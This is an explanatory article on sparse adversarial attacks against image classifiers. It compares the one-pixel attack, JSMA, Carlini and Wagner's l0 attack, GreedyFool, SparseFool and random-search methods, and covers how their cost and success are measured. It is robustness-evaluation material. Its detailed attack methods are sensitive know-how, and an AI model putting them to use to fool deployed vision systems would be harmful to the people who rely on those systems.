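# Sparsity and running time in adversarial attacks, and when slower sparse attacks are worth it

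## What a sparse attack changes and how its cost is counted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each image to one class from a fixed list. A sparse adversarial attack changes only a few parts of the input, usually a few pixels, while a dense attack may change every part slightly. Sparse attacks often need more computation, so anyone who tests a model's robustness has to decide whether the extra computation is worthwhile. To decide, they need to measure both the size of a change and the computation used to find it.

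CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed only one pixel per image, so five numbers describe each change: the pixel's two coordinates and its three new colour values. For one photograph of a dog, they found a one-pixel change that produced each of the nine wrong classes, but such images were rare. Among images that the networks had classified correctly, changing one pixel could cause an error in 22.6% to 35.2% of cases, depending on the network.

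### Measuring the size of a change

Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and δ = x′ − x for the perturbation. Each single number in the image is a feature, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The usual measures of δ belong to one family, the p-norms, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as

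$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

With p = 1, the formula sums the absolute values of the changes (the l1 norm). With p = 2, it gives ordinary straight-line distance (l2). As p goes to infinity, it approaches the size of the largest single change (l-infinity). The l0 "norm" is the number of nonzero entries in δ. It is called a norm by convention, although the formula is undefined at p = 0.

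Two hypothetical perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image show how much the measures can differ. The first changes one pixel from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to pure red, (1, 0, 0). The second raises or lowers every feature by 0.03.

| | One pixel, large change | Every feature, by 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 1 | 1,024 |
| Features changed | 3 | 3,072 |
| l1 | 2.2 | 92.2 |
| l2 | 1.30 | 1.66 |
| l-infinity | 0.9 | 0.03 |

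The one-pixel change is thirty times larger than the other change when measured by l-infinity, but smaller by every other measure. Carlini and Wagner decline to rank the norms because none matches human perception perfectly. A sparse attack usually limits only l0 and lets each changed pixel take any value in the permitted range. The changed pixels are visible to anyone who looks closely, but they cover little of the image. According to *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a network that is vulnerable to the usual attacks may withstand a one-pixel attack, and the reverse can also happen.

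Some papers on sparse attacks count changed pixels, while others count changed features, meaning single colour channels. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colours differs, because they see little meaning in an attacker who can alter one colour plane but not another. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, test both versions and warn that the two are "not directly comparable".

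A budget of 50 features is stricter than a budget of 50 pixels. Images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, are commonly used at 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, which hold 150,528 features, three per pixel. A budget of 50 pixels covers about 0.1% of the pixels and allows changes to as many as 150 features. A budget of 50 features covers about 0.03% of the features, which may be spread over 50 pixels or as few as 17. Every perturbation within the feature budget therefore also fits the pixel budget, but most perturbations within the pixel budget exceed the feature budget.

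The results of Croce and colleagues depend on whether the attack's limit is counted in pixels or features. Their random-search attack left one ImageNet network wrong on 98.2% of test images when it could change 50 pixels, and on 92.8% when it could change 50 features. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained against attacks, moving from 24 pixels to 24 features cut the error from 85.7% to 63.4% on one and from 81.0% to 38.3% on the other. A reader who overlooked the unit could mistake the feature results for those of a much weaker attack. Below, the pixel budget k is the largest number of pixels an attack may change, and the support is the set of pixels that a perturbation changes.

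### Goals, access and the two kinds of search

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. If f_c(x) is the score of class c and y is the true class, an untargeted attack succeeds when

$$\arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y,$$

so any wrong class will do. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong class t:

$$\arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) = t.$$

The margin is f_y minus the highest score among the other classes. An untargeted attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero. For a targeted attack, a negative margin is necessary but not sufficient, because the class with the highest score may not be t.

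The relevant goal depends on the attacker's purpose. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware detection, where the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. A targeted result also depends on how the evaluator picks the target class t. Carlini and Wagner report results for three choices: a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class for each image, and the hardest.

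Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model and all its parameters, and can compute the gradient, which measures how fast and in which direction the score changes when each feature changes slightly. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Carlini and colleagues note that black-box access varies, since the model may return a probability for each class or only the winning label, and the number of submissions may be limited. The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues needs the class probabilities but no gradient, so they call it semi-black-box.

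Sparse attacks further divide by the question they answer. A minimum-count attack looks for the smallest number of changed pixels that still causes an error:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{such that the model errs on } x+\delta.$$

A fixed-budget attack is given k in advance and only has to find some δ with ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k that makes the model err. Changing fewer than k pixels brings no added benefit, whereas a minimum-norm attack tries to change as few pixels as possible. These two goals match two definitions of robustness that Carlini and colleagues describe, the worst loss within a given budget and the average smallest distance to an error.

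Minimum-count and fixed-budget attacks report different results, which makes them harder to compare. The natural summary for a minimum-count attack is a median. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) plots the median perturbation size against the number of queries, and omits the curve where the attack succeeds on fewer than half of the images. To compare the two kinds of attack, an evaluator can choose a k and count the images for which the minimum-count attack needed to change k pixels or fewer. If three images needed 7, 12 and 30 changed pixels, the attack succeeds on one of them at k = 10 and on two at k = 20. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) scores a minimum-count attack this way. That puts the attack at some disadvantage, because it minimises the number of changed features and the score counts changed pixels.

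### The dense attacks used for comparison

Claims that sparse attacks are slow usually compare them with one of two dense attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the model's loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) once, and then moves every feature by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

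$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)).$$

The targeted version subtracts the step instead, using the loss for the target class. One step can be enough because the small changes add up. In a linear model with n features and an average weight of size m, the output shifts by εmn, which grows with the number of features even though the change to each feature does not. In the best-known example, an attack with an ε of 0.007, the smallest difference between values in an 8-bit image, made a network label a photograph of a panda "gibbon".

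Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size. After each step it projects the image back into the permitted region, which under an l-infinity limit means resetting any feature that has moved by more than ε to the edge of its range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from many random points near each image and found that the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. On one image, 100,000 restarts ended at very similar loss values. This is evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case under an l-infinity limit, though they accept that isolated better solutions could exist.

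FGSM is a poor baseline for comparing speed. Carlini and Wagner point out that its design favours speed over finding the smallest perturbation. Carlini and colleagues advise against using it as the only attack in an evaluation, because many defences stop it almost completely but remain vulnerable to stronger attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced FGSM, cut one network's error rate under the attack from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on FGSM examples. PGD is the fairer baseline for a sparse attack meant to measure robustness.

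### Units of cost

Researchers measure the resources an attack uses in four ways. An iteration is one pass through the attack's main loop. A query is one submission of an input to the model. A forward-pass unit is the computation needed to evaluate the model once on one image. Wall-clock time is the number of seconds the attack takes on a particular machine.

Iterations are the least comparable of these, because the amount of work per iteration differs between attacks. Su and colleagues used differential evolution, a search that keeps a population of candidate changes and replaces the weaker ones. Each iteration tested 400 new candidates, so 100 iterations required 40,000 model evaluations. A random search that tries one candidate at a time requires 100 evaluations for the same number of iterations.

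Forward-pass units correct for most of this. To obtain a gradient, the attack has to run the model forward and then backward, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* follows earlier work in counting the backward pass as two units. One gradient step therefore costs three units, and one query costs one:

- 10,000 gradient steps: 10,000 × (1 + 2) = 30,000 units per image
- 10,000 queries: 10,000 × 1 = 10,000 units per image

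So two attacks that both ran "for 10,000 iterations" may differ threefold in computation. On the same scale, FGSM takes 3 units and a 100-step PGD run takes 300. The one-pixel attack needed an average of between 12,400 and 20,000 evaluations to produce an adversarial image on three CIFAR-10 networks, more than 4,000 times the computation of FGSM. It used no gradients, so part of that gap comes from its more limited access to the model rather than from sparsity.

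These totals are usually upper bounds, because many attacks stop processing an image once they succeed on it. They run to the step limit, the number of iterations or queries after which they give up, only on resistant images.

Counting a backward pass as two units is a convention, and the unit count leaves out the attack's own bookkeeping and the quality of its code. Croce and colleagues state that the forward pass dominates the running time of their random search, which would make units a good guide to seconds. But *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that 10,000 queries of that search took 1.6 to 3.1 times as long as 10,000 steps of a gradient attack, where the unit count predicts a third as long. Units are better suited to comparing algorithms, because a time in seconds applies only to one implementation on one machine. In the black-box setting, the number of queries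 also matters in its own right, because the model's owner may limit it however little computation each query takes.

### Success rate and robust accuracy

Attack success rate is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, but papers use different denominators. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all samples. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* excludes images that the model misclassified before the attack, as do Croce and colleagues when they report success rates. Robust accuracy is defined more consistently, as the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly both before and under attack. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

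Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 720 of those. The attack's success rate is 80% on the correctly classified images, or 72% on all images, and the model's robust accuracy is 18%. A second model classifies 600 images correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify 420 of those. Its robust accuracy is also 18%, but the success rate on its correctly classified images is 70%. Robust accuracy reflects both the model's ordinary errors and those caused by the attack, which is why *RobustBlack* (2024) prefers success rate when it compares models of different initial accuracy. Both measures rank two attacks the same way when the model and images are the same.

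Neither of them measures robustness itself. A model is robust on an image if no permitted perturbation causes an error, but an attack tries only some of them. When an attack succeeds, the perturbation it found proves that the model is not robust on that image. When it fails, there may be no such perturbation, or the search may have missed one or reached its step limit too early. The robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no permitted perturbation can succeed, and Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs are often computationally intractable even for networks of modest size.

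The bound can be very loose. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist sparse attacks, using attacks that can change up to 20 pixels. The network still classified 75.4% of the images correctly after 10,000 steps of a gradient-based attack, but only 35.2% after a random search that used no gradients and a third as many units. Only 31.9% of the images withstood all four main attacks in the comparison, so running the gradient-based attack alone would have overstated the network's robustness by more than a factor of two.

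## Why allowing fewer changed pixels lengthens the search

The number of possible supports (sets of pixels to change) doesn't explain why sparser attacks take longer, because it falls as the pixel limit falls. There are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, but only about 9 × 10¹² ways to choose 5. If this number determined the running time, an attack limited to 5 pixels would finish far sooner than one allowed 20.

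An attack that tries every possibility does finish sooner when fewer pixels may change. With a budget of one pixel, it can test each of the image's 1,024 pixels in the eight extreme colours (every channel at 0 or 1) with 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 model evaluations. With five pixels, testing every possible set of pixels in just one combination of colours would take almost six years at 50,000 evaluations per second. Practical attacks therefore test only a tiny fraction of these sets, and their running time depends on how rare the successful ones are.

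As the budget shrinks, the number of successful supports falls much faster than the total number of supports. Suppose 50 of the 1,024 pixels are helpful to the attacker, and the model errs once at least 10 of those are changed. About one in 250 million supports of 20 pixels succeeds. A support of 10 pixels succeeds only if all 10 are helpful, which is true of about one in 3 × 10¹³. Halving the budget therefore makes successful supports roughly 130,000 times rarer. With a budget of 5 pixels, no support succeeds, so the attack runs to its step limit.

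### NP-hardness and the single image

Allowing fewer changed pixels may also lengthen the search because minimising the l0 norm is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has such an algorithm, an assumption written as P ≠ NP.

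*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard it is to decide whether flipping at most k features can change a model's output, when every feature is either 0 or 1. For a perceptron, which adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold, this is easy to compute. The attacker ranks the features by how far each flip would move the sum towards the other class, flips the best k, and checks whether the output changes. This works because the effect of one flip on the sum does not depend on the others.

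In a neural network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, one flip can alter the effect of another, so the k best single flips may not be the best set of k. Barceló and colleagues prove that for these networks the question is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. Their proof translates vertex cover, a graph problem known to be hard, into a question about flipping features of a network with only a few layers.

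Unless P = NP, no fast attack can find the smallest successful change for every network and input. The pixel count that a minimum-count attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum. Checking that a perturbation succeeds takes one forward pass, but there is no known way to check as quickly that no smaller one would succeed.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks and inputs, including networks constructed to encode a difficult graph, so it does not predict how long an attack will take on a particular photograph. Attacking a trained classifier on an ordinary image may be much easier. NP-hardness also does not imply that a smaller k takes longer, since exhaustive search gets faster as k falls. Vertex cover can be solved in time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the graph, which is manageable when k is small. Results by Barceló and colleagues suggest that no comparable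 algorithm exists for deep ReLU networks, but these are also worst-case results.

Settling for an approximate answer does not remove the worst-case difficulty. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) review the same minimum-change problem in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, where the smallest change that alters a model's decision serves as an explanation of it. They prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer can guarantee a result within even an exponential factor of the optimum. Their theorem assumes binary features and measures the size of the change combined with the error in the model's output, so the result is not about pixel counts alone. They describe continuous features as largely unexplored and accept that heuristics can be useful on problems that are hard in the worst case.

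### Why gradients help less

A dense attack doesn't have to choose which pixels to change, and it changes each one only slightly, so the gradient predicts the effect fairly well. A sparse attack changes a few pixels by a large amount, often from one end of the colour range to the other, which makes the gradient's prediction much less reliable.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* puts a bound on the error. Let C be the number of colour channels, v the change to pixel i, and g_i the gradient of the margin with respect to that pixel's channels. The linear prediction for the change in margin is the inner product ⟨g_i, v⟩. Let λ_i measure the local curvature: when the pixel's colour moves by some distance, the gradient changes by at most λ_i times that distance. The paper's Lemma 1 states that the true change in margin, Δm, satisfies

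$$|\Delta m - \langle g_i, v\rangle| \le \frac{\lambda_i \|v\|_2^2}{2} \le \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}.$$

As the pixel moves towards its new colour, the gradient can drift from its starting value by at most λ_i times the distance covered. Adding up this drift over the whole move gives the first bound. The second follows because no channel can move by more than 1. For a colour image C is 3, so the error can be as large as 1.5λ_i.

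The gradient's prediction is much more reliable for small changes to a pixel. If each channel moves by 0.03, the error is at most 0.00135λ_i. Moving each channel by 1 instead multiplies the predicted effect by about 33 and the bound on the error by about 1,100, so the possible error grows about 33-fold relative to the prediction. A change of that size is guaranteed to help only if the predicted fall in the margin exceeds 1.5λ_i.

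The lemma does not show how large the errors are in practice, because the curvature λ_i is unknown. Its assumption also holds only piecewise, because the gradient of a ReLU network can jump. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* therefore also measures the errors directly. It pauses the search before step 1,000 on images that the search has not yet broken, tries adding each unchanged pixel in the colour favoured by the gradient, and computes the correlation between the predicted and true changes in margin.

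| Models | Correlation of predicted with true change |
|---|---|
| Nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against dense attacks | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | −0.09 |
| Two CIFAR-10 networks trained against sparse attacks | −0.29 and −0.13 |
| Five ImageNet networks | −0.21 to 0.04 |

On two of the ImageNet networks, changing the pixels that the gradient predicted would help the attack most made the attack worse. For the top 0.1% of pixels, the gradient predicted an average fall in the margin of 0.07 to 0.08, but the margin rose by 0.02 to 0.05.

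These measurements come from images on which many steps had already failed, so they may understate how much the gradient helps on easier ones. A weak correlation can still be useful. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against dense attacks, pixels and colours suggested by the gradient produced an improvement 2.1 to 4.6 times as often as random suggestions. The gradient was also better at predicting the effect of restoring a changed pixel, with a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 on the four ImageNet networks trained against attacks. It can guide a sparse search on many models, but the result still has to be tested.

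The shape of the permitted region also makes the search harder. Under an l-infinity limit, the average of two permitted perturbations is also permitted. This property, called convexity, makes optimisation easier, but it doesn't hold under a pixel budget. With k = 1, an attacker may change either the top-left pixel or the bottom-right one, but the average of those two perturbations changes both. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) note in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* that strong l0 perturbations need more steps than strong l1, l2 and l-infinity ones.

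Experiments by Zhong and colleagues suggest that choosing the pixels is the main problem. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on examples from a gradient-based sparse attack, then tested them with a stronger set of attacks allowed to change 20 pixels. One training method gave a robust accuracy of 36.2% with 20 attack steps per training example and 0% with a single step. To find out what was wrong with the one-step perturbations, they shrank them while keeping the same pixels. One network still classified at least 69.1% of the images correctly at every scale they tried, although the stronger attacks fooled it on every image. The one-step attack had changed the wrong pixels, and changing them by a different amount did not help. This is an extreme case because the network had trained on that same attack, and attacks that take more steps can correct some of their early choices.

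### How long random swaps take

If the gradient gives little guidance, an attack can still make progress by trying random changes and keeping those that help. A simple model in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows how the pixel budget affects the time this takes. It uses the following quantities:

- N is the number of pixels in the image, and k is the number in the support.
- H is a fixed set of helpful pixels, and γ is the number of pixels in it.
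- r is the number of helpful pixels that the support must contain for the attack to succeed.
- j is the number of helpful pixels in the support at a given moment, and j₀ is the number at the start.

The model is additive: each helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount a, whatever the rest of the support contains. If m₀ is the margin with no helpful pixels changed and S is the support, the margin is

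$$m(S) = m_0 - a\,|S \cap H|.$$

For example, if m₀ = 4.75 and a = 0.5, nine helpful pixels leave the margin at 0.25 and ten bring it to −0.25, so r = 10.

At each step, the search picks one pixel from the support at random, restores it, and changes a random pixel outside the support instead. It keeps the swap only if the margin falls. This happens when the restored pixel was unhelpful and the new one is helpful. Since k − j of the k pixels in the support are unhelpful, and γ − j of the N − k pixels outside it are helpful, the chance of an improvement is

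$$p_j = \frac{k-j}{k}\cdot\frac{\gamma-j}{N-k}.$$

An event with probability p_j takes 1/p_j attempts on average. Each success raises j by one, and the search never loses a helpful pixel, because it rejects any swap that does not lower the margin. Adding up the waiting times from j₀ to r − 1, and taking out the factor k(N − k) that they all share, gives the paper's Proposition 2, the expected number of steps:

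$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] = k(N-k)\sum_{j=j_0}^{r-1} \frac{1}{(k-j)(\gamma-j)}.$$

Croce and colleagues had already derived this sum for the case r = k and j₀ = 0, where every pixel in the final support must be helpful. They compare it to the coupon collector's problem, in which a person buys random coupons until they have a full set and waits longest for the last few.

In the paper's example, with N = 1,024, k = 20, γ = 50, r = 10 and j₀ = 0, the search takes about 300 steps. Each step needs one forward pass, so the search uses about 300 forward-pass units, the same as a 100-step PGD run. The same formula gives about 248 steps for k = 40 and about 687 for k = 10, though the paper does not calculate these two values.

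| Pixel budget k | Steps to gain the first helpful pixel | Steps to gain the tenth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 31 | 248 |
| 20 | 20 | 45 | 300 |
| 10 | 20 | 247 | 687 |

A tight budget lengthens the search mainly because it leaves little room in the support for pixels that do not help. The first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps to find at every budget, because it can replace any pixel in the support. The difference appears near the end of the search. When a support of 40 contains nine helpful pixels, restoring a random pixel is harmless 31 times out of 40. When a support of 10 contains nine, only one pixel can be restored without loss, so nine out of ten swaps fail whichever new pixel is chosen. Finding another helpful pixel is about equally hard in both cases.

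For the same reason, running time does not grow in proportion to sparsity. Cutting the budget from 40 pixels to 20 adds only about 50 steps, while cutting it from 20 to 10 adds almost 390. The number of steps rises steeply only as k approaches r, and below r the attack cannot succeed. Because r depends on the input, the same k can be well above r for one image and close to it for another.

Keeping only the improvements is essential to these short times. Consider an attack that accepts every move and whose gradients carry no information about which pixels are helpful. It cannot build up helpful pixels one at a time, so it has to come across enough of them at once. Any particular group of r pixels in the support consists entirely of helpful pixels with probability at most (γ/N)ʳ, and there are $\binom{k}{r}$ such groups. The second part of the paper's Proposition 1 therefore bounds the chance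 that any one support succeeds by

$$\binom{k}{r}\left(\frac{\gamma}{N}\right)^r.$$

For k = 20 in the same example, this probability is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, or one success in about 7 × 10⁷ steps, compared with 300 steps for the search that keeps only improvements. Real gradient attacks rarely search this blindly, so the gap is smaller in practice, but still substantial. When the paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), had to accept every move, the share of images that withstood it rose by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points.

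### Where the model departs from real attacks

The assumption of additive effects has some experimental support. In the measurements described above, the effect of a swap closely matched the sum of the separate effects of adding one pixel and restoring the other, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. This is compatible with the poor predictions from gradients, since the response to one pixel's colour can be strongly curved even if the effects of two pixels add up. But the test covers only single swaps, so it does not show that the effects of ten pixels add up, or that a pixel that helps early in a search still helps later. If two pixels lower the margin only when both change, a search that swaps one at a time and rejects every setback can get stuck, which never happens in the additive model.

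In the model, the same pixels are also helpful at every budget, and all are equally strong. In a real image some pixels matter more than others, and a small support may need the strongest. At k = 10, reducing the number of helpful pixels from 50 to 20 raises the expected time from 687 steps to about 2,300. If exactly 10 pixels are helpful and the attack has to find all of them, the expected time is about 15,700 steps. Croce and colleagues note about their own analysis that an attack usually needs only a good enough support, which can take far less computation to find than the best one.

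The model assumes that the search picks pixels uniformly at random and gives each one its best colour. If an attack instead picks among the eight extreme colours at random, and only one of them works for each helpful pixel, the 300 steps become roughly 2,400. Attacks can also save steps by using gradients to choose candidate pixels or by swapping several pixels at once early in the search. The step counts therefore illustrate how the pixel budget affects the search, but they don't predict how many steps a particular attack will need.

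Results from real networks agree with the direction of the effect. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports tests of Croce and colleagues' random search on a CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity attacks, with 10,000 queries per image. Robust accuracy was 1.0% when the search could change 30 pixels, 11.4% with 15, 24.9% with 10 and 45.5% with 5. On an ImageNet network, Croce and colleagues report that with 150 pixels their search succeeded on every image the network had classified correctly, using a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25. With 50 pixels, the search still failed on 9 of the 500 test images after 10,000 queries. Those nine alone add at least 180 queries to the average per image, which is more than the entire average at 150 pixels. Some of them may have no set of 50 pixels that would fool the network, in which case a longer search would also have failed.

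## Attacks that look for the fewest changed pixels

A minimum-count attack has no fixed pixel budget, so after it finds an error, it has to keep reducing the number of changed pixels. Since no fast algorithm can guarantee the minimum for every network, these attacks approximate it. Some build up a set of pixels or cut one down, while others replace the pixel count with a quantity that is easier to minimise. The choice of approximation determines which steps take the most time and how many pixels the attack changes unnecessarily.

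### Growing and shrinking the set of pixels

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced an early attack of this kind in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), later known as the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). They tested it on MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. The attack is targeted, and its saliency map scores how much the attacker would gain by brightening each part of the image.

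Brightening a pixel clearly helps if it raises the network's output F_t for the target class t and lowers the sum of the outputs for all other classes. Few single pixels do both, so JSMA scores pairs. For features p and q it computes

$$\alpha = \sum_{i\in\{p,q\}} \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta = \sum_{i\in\{p,q\}}\sum_{j\neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i},$$

and picks the pair with the largest −αβ among those with α > 0 and β < 0. In an example that Papernot and colleagues give, one pixel has derivatives of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the others, and another has −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, because the first would also raise the other classes and the second would lower the target. Together they give α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, for a score of 26.55.

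The attack sets both pixels of the best pair to full brightness, removes them from the search and recomputes the derivatives. It repeats this until the network outputs the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit. The result is sparse because each round changes only two pixels and the attack stops at the first success. The attack never restores a pixel, even if later changes make an earlier one unnecessary. With a limit of 14.5% of the pixels, which allows 56 rounds, JSMA succeeded in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts. Successful attempts changed about 32 pixels on average.

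JSMA spends most of its running time scoring pairs of features. An MNIST image has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, has 268,203 features and therefore about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ pairs, which the attack has to score again in every round. Scoring a pair only requires adding up derivatives that the attack has already computed, not evaluating the model again, so counting forward passes leaves out most of the computation. Carlini and Wagner found that the search over pairs took too much computation to run JSMA on ImageNet. When they dropped this search, the attack's success rate fell dramatically.

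Carlini and Wagner's own l0 attack works in the opposite direction. It starts with permission to change every pixel and withdraws that permission step by step. Each round uses their l2 attack, a dense attack that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ 0\Big).$$

Here Z_i is the logit of class i, meaning its raw score before the network converts scores to probabilities. The function f is zero once no other class scores higher than the target, and the constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to success compared with a small perturbation. A round has three steps:

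1. Run the l2 attack on the pixels that are still free to change.
2. Estimate how much each pixel contributes to the success, by multiplying its change by the gradient of f at the altered image.
3. Freeze the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value.

The rounds continue until the l2 attack fails. The result is the last successful image, which is sparse because each round froze more pixels. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change, instead of using the estimate in step 2, led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

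The repeated l2 attacks take up most of the running time. If each round freezes one pixel, it takes 768 rounds to go from MNIST's 784 pixels to 16, the average for random target classes. On ImageNet, it takes almost 89,000 rounds to go from 89,401 pixels to the average of 410. To shorten the rounds, Carlini and Wagner start each one from the previous solution, which is usually close to the new one. They say the attack is about as fast as a single l2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but substantially slower on ImageNet.

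The search for c adds to the running time. The attack starts with a value such as 10⁻⁴, doubles it after every failure and stops once it exceeds a limit such as 10¹⁰, so one search can take up to 47 doublings. The rounds end only when no value of c works, so even an easy image involves one failed search.

Carlini and Wagner call the resulting set of pixels "minimal (but possibly not minimum)", because the attack could not remove another pixel from it but a different, smaller set may exist. The attack still changed far fewer pixels than JSMA on the same MNIST task, with an average of 16 compared with 45 or 56, depending on the version of JSMA.

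*GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) grows the set of changed pixels and then shrinks it. In the first stage, it computes the gradient of the margin at the current image and selects the unchanged pixel with the largest gradient. It then moves all the selected pixels, including those from earlier rounds, along the gradient. It repeats these steps until the network makes an error. In the second stage, it removes unnecessary changes by restoring the pixel with the smallest change and rescaling the rest of the perturbation to a range of strengths. If the network still makes an error at any of these strengths, the pixel stays restored. Otherwise, the attack marks the pixel as necessary and moves on to the next.

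Dong and colleagues used GreedyFool to attack an ImageNet network, limiting each change to 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The first stage alone changed an average of 537 pixels, and the second stage cut this to 427, so about a fifth of the pixels were redundant. Some of this redundancy probably comes from a shortcut in the first stage. When the limit on each change is below 128, GreedyFool adds one pixel in the first round, two in the second and so on. It can then reach 537 pixels in about 33 rounds instead of 537, but it has to choose several pixels at a time from the same gradient.

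GreedyFool also uses the gradient's values, whereas FGSM uses only their signs. When Dong and colleagues replaced the values with their signs, GreedyFool's first stage needed an average of 1,149 pixels instead of 537. They note that the difference is negligible for dense attacks. A dense perturbation can succeed with a poor direction because it adds up contributions from hundreds of thousands of features, but a sparse one changes too few pixels to do this.

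The two stages need very different amounts of computation. Each round of the first stage needs one forward and one backward pass, or three units. When pixels could take any value, GreedyFool needed a median of 27 pixels on ImageNet, and adding 27 pixels one at a time takes 81 units. The second stage may test up to 255 strengths for each pixel, which is up to 27 × 255 = 6,885 forward passes if all 27 pixels are necessary. GreedyFool evaluates the strengths together in one batch, so this stage takes much less time than the same number of separate passes would.

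The full version of GreedyFool gives up some sparsity to make the changes harder to notice. A second neural network estimates where a change would be most visible, and the attack avoids those pixels. In the experiment with the limit of 10, this raised the median number of changed pixels from 161 to 222.5. The second network is better left off when the only goal is to change as few pixels as possible.

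### Replacing the pixel count with an easier problem

Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, took a geometric route. The decision boundary is the surface where the network's answer switches from one class to another. Near a typical image this surface is almost flat, and with a flat boundary a sparse perturbation is easy to compute. SparseFool repeats three steps until the network errs:

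1. Use DeepFool, a fast dense attack, to find a point x_B on the boundary close to the current image.
2. Compute the gradient there, which gives a vector w perpendicular to the boundary. SparseFool treats the boundary as the flat surface through x_B at right angles to w.
3. Find the perturbation r with the smallest l1 norm that reaches this surface and keeps every feature in its permitted range:

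$$\min_r \|r\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad w^\top(x+r) = w^\top x_B, \quad 0 \le x+r \le 1.$$

The third step changes features one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight in w. It moves each feature until it reaches the end of its range, and stops as soon as the image reaches the surface. The resulting perturbations are sparse because a unit of change moves the image furthest toward the surface when it is applied to the feature with the largest weight, so fewer features need to change.

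The l1 norm is still only a substitute for the number of changed features, and a perturbation with a smaller l1 norm can change more features. Suppose the perturbation has to move the weighted sum by 0.9. Feature A has a weight of 1.0 but can move by only 0.1 before it reaches the end of its range, while feature B has a weight of 0.9 and can move by 1. SparseFool would move A by 0.1 and B by 0.89, for an l1 norm of 0.99. Changing B alone would also work, but its l1 norm would be 1.

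Limits on valid pixel values matter much more for sparse attacks than for dense ones, because a sparse attack changes a few pixels as much as it can. An l1 version of DeepFool that ignored these limits fooled an ImageNet network on almost every image while changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels. After Modas and colleagues clipped the results to valid colours, only 13% of the images still fooled the network.

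In each round, SparseFool evaluates the model only to run DeepFool and compute the gradient. Solving the l1 problem requires no evaluations because it involves only w and the current image. A single parameter λ, which is at least 1, controls how far beyond the boundary the attack aims. Values close to 1 give sparser perturbations, but the attack needs more rounds and fails more often. With larger values, it may finish in one round but changes more pixels. In tests on CIFAR-10, SparseFool found perturbations 2.4 times sparser than those of JSMA and ran about 15 times as fast.

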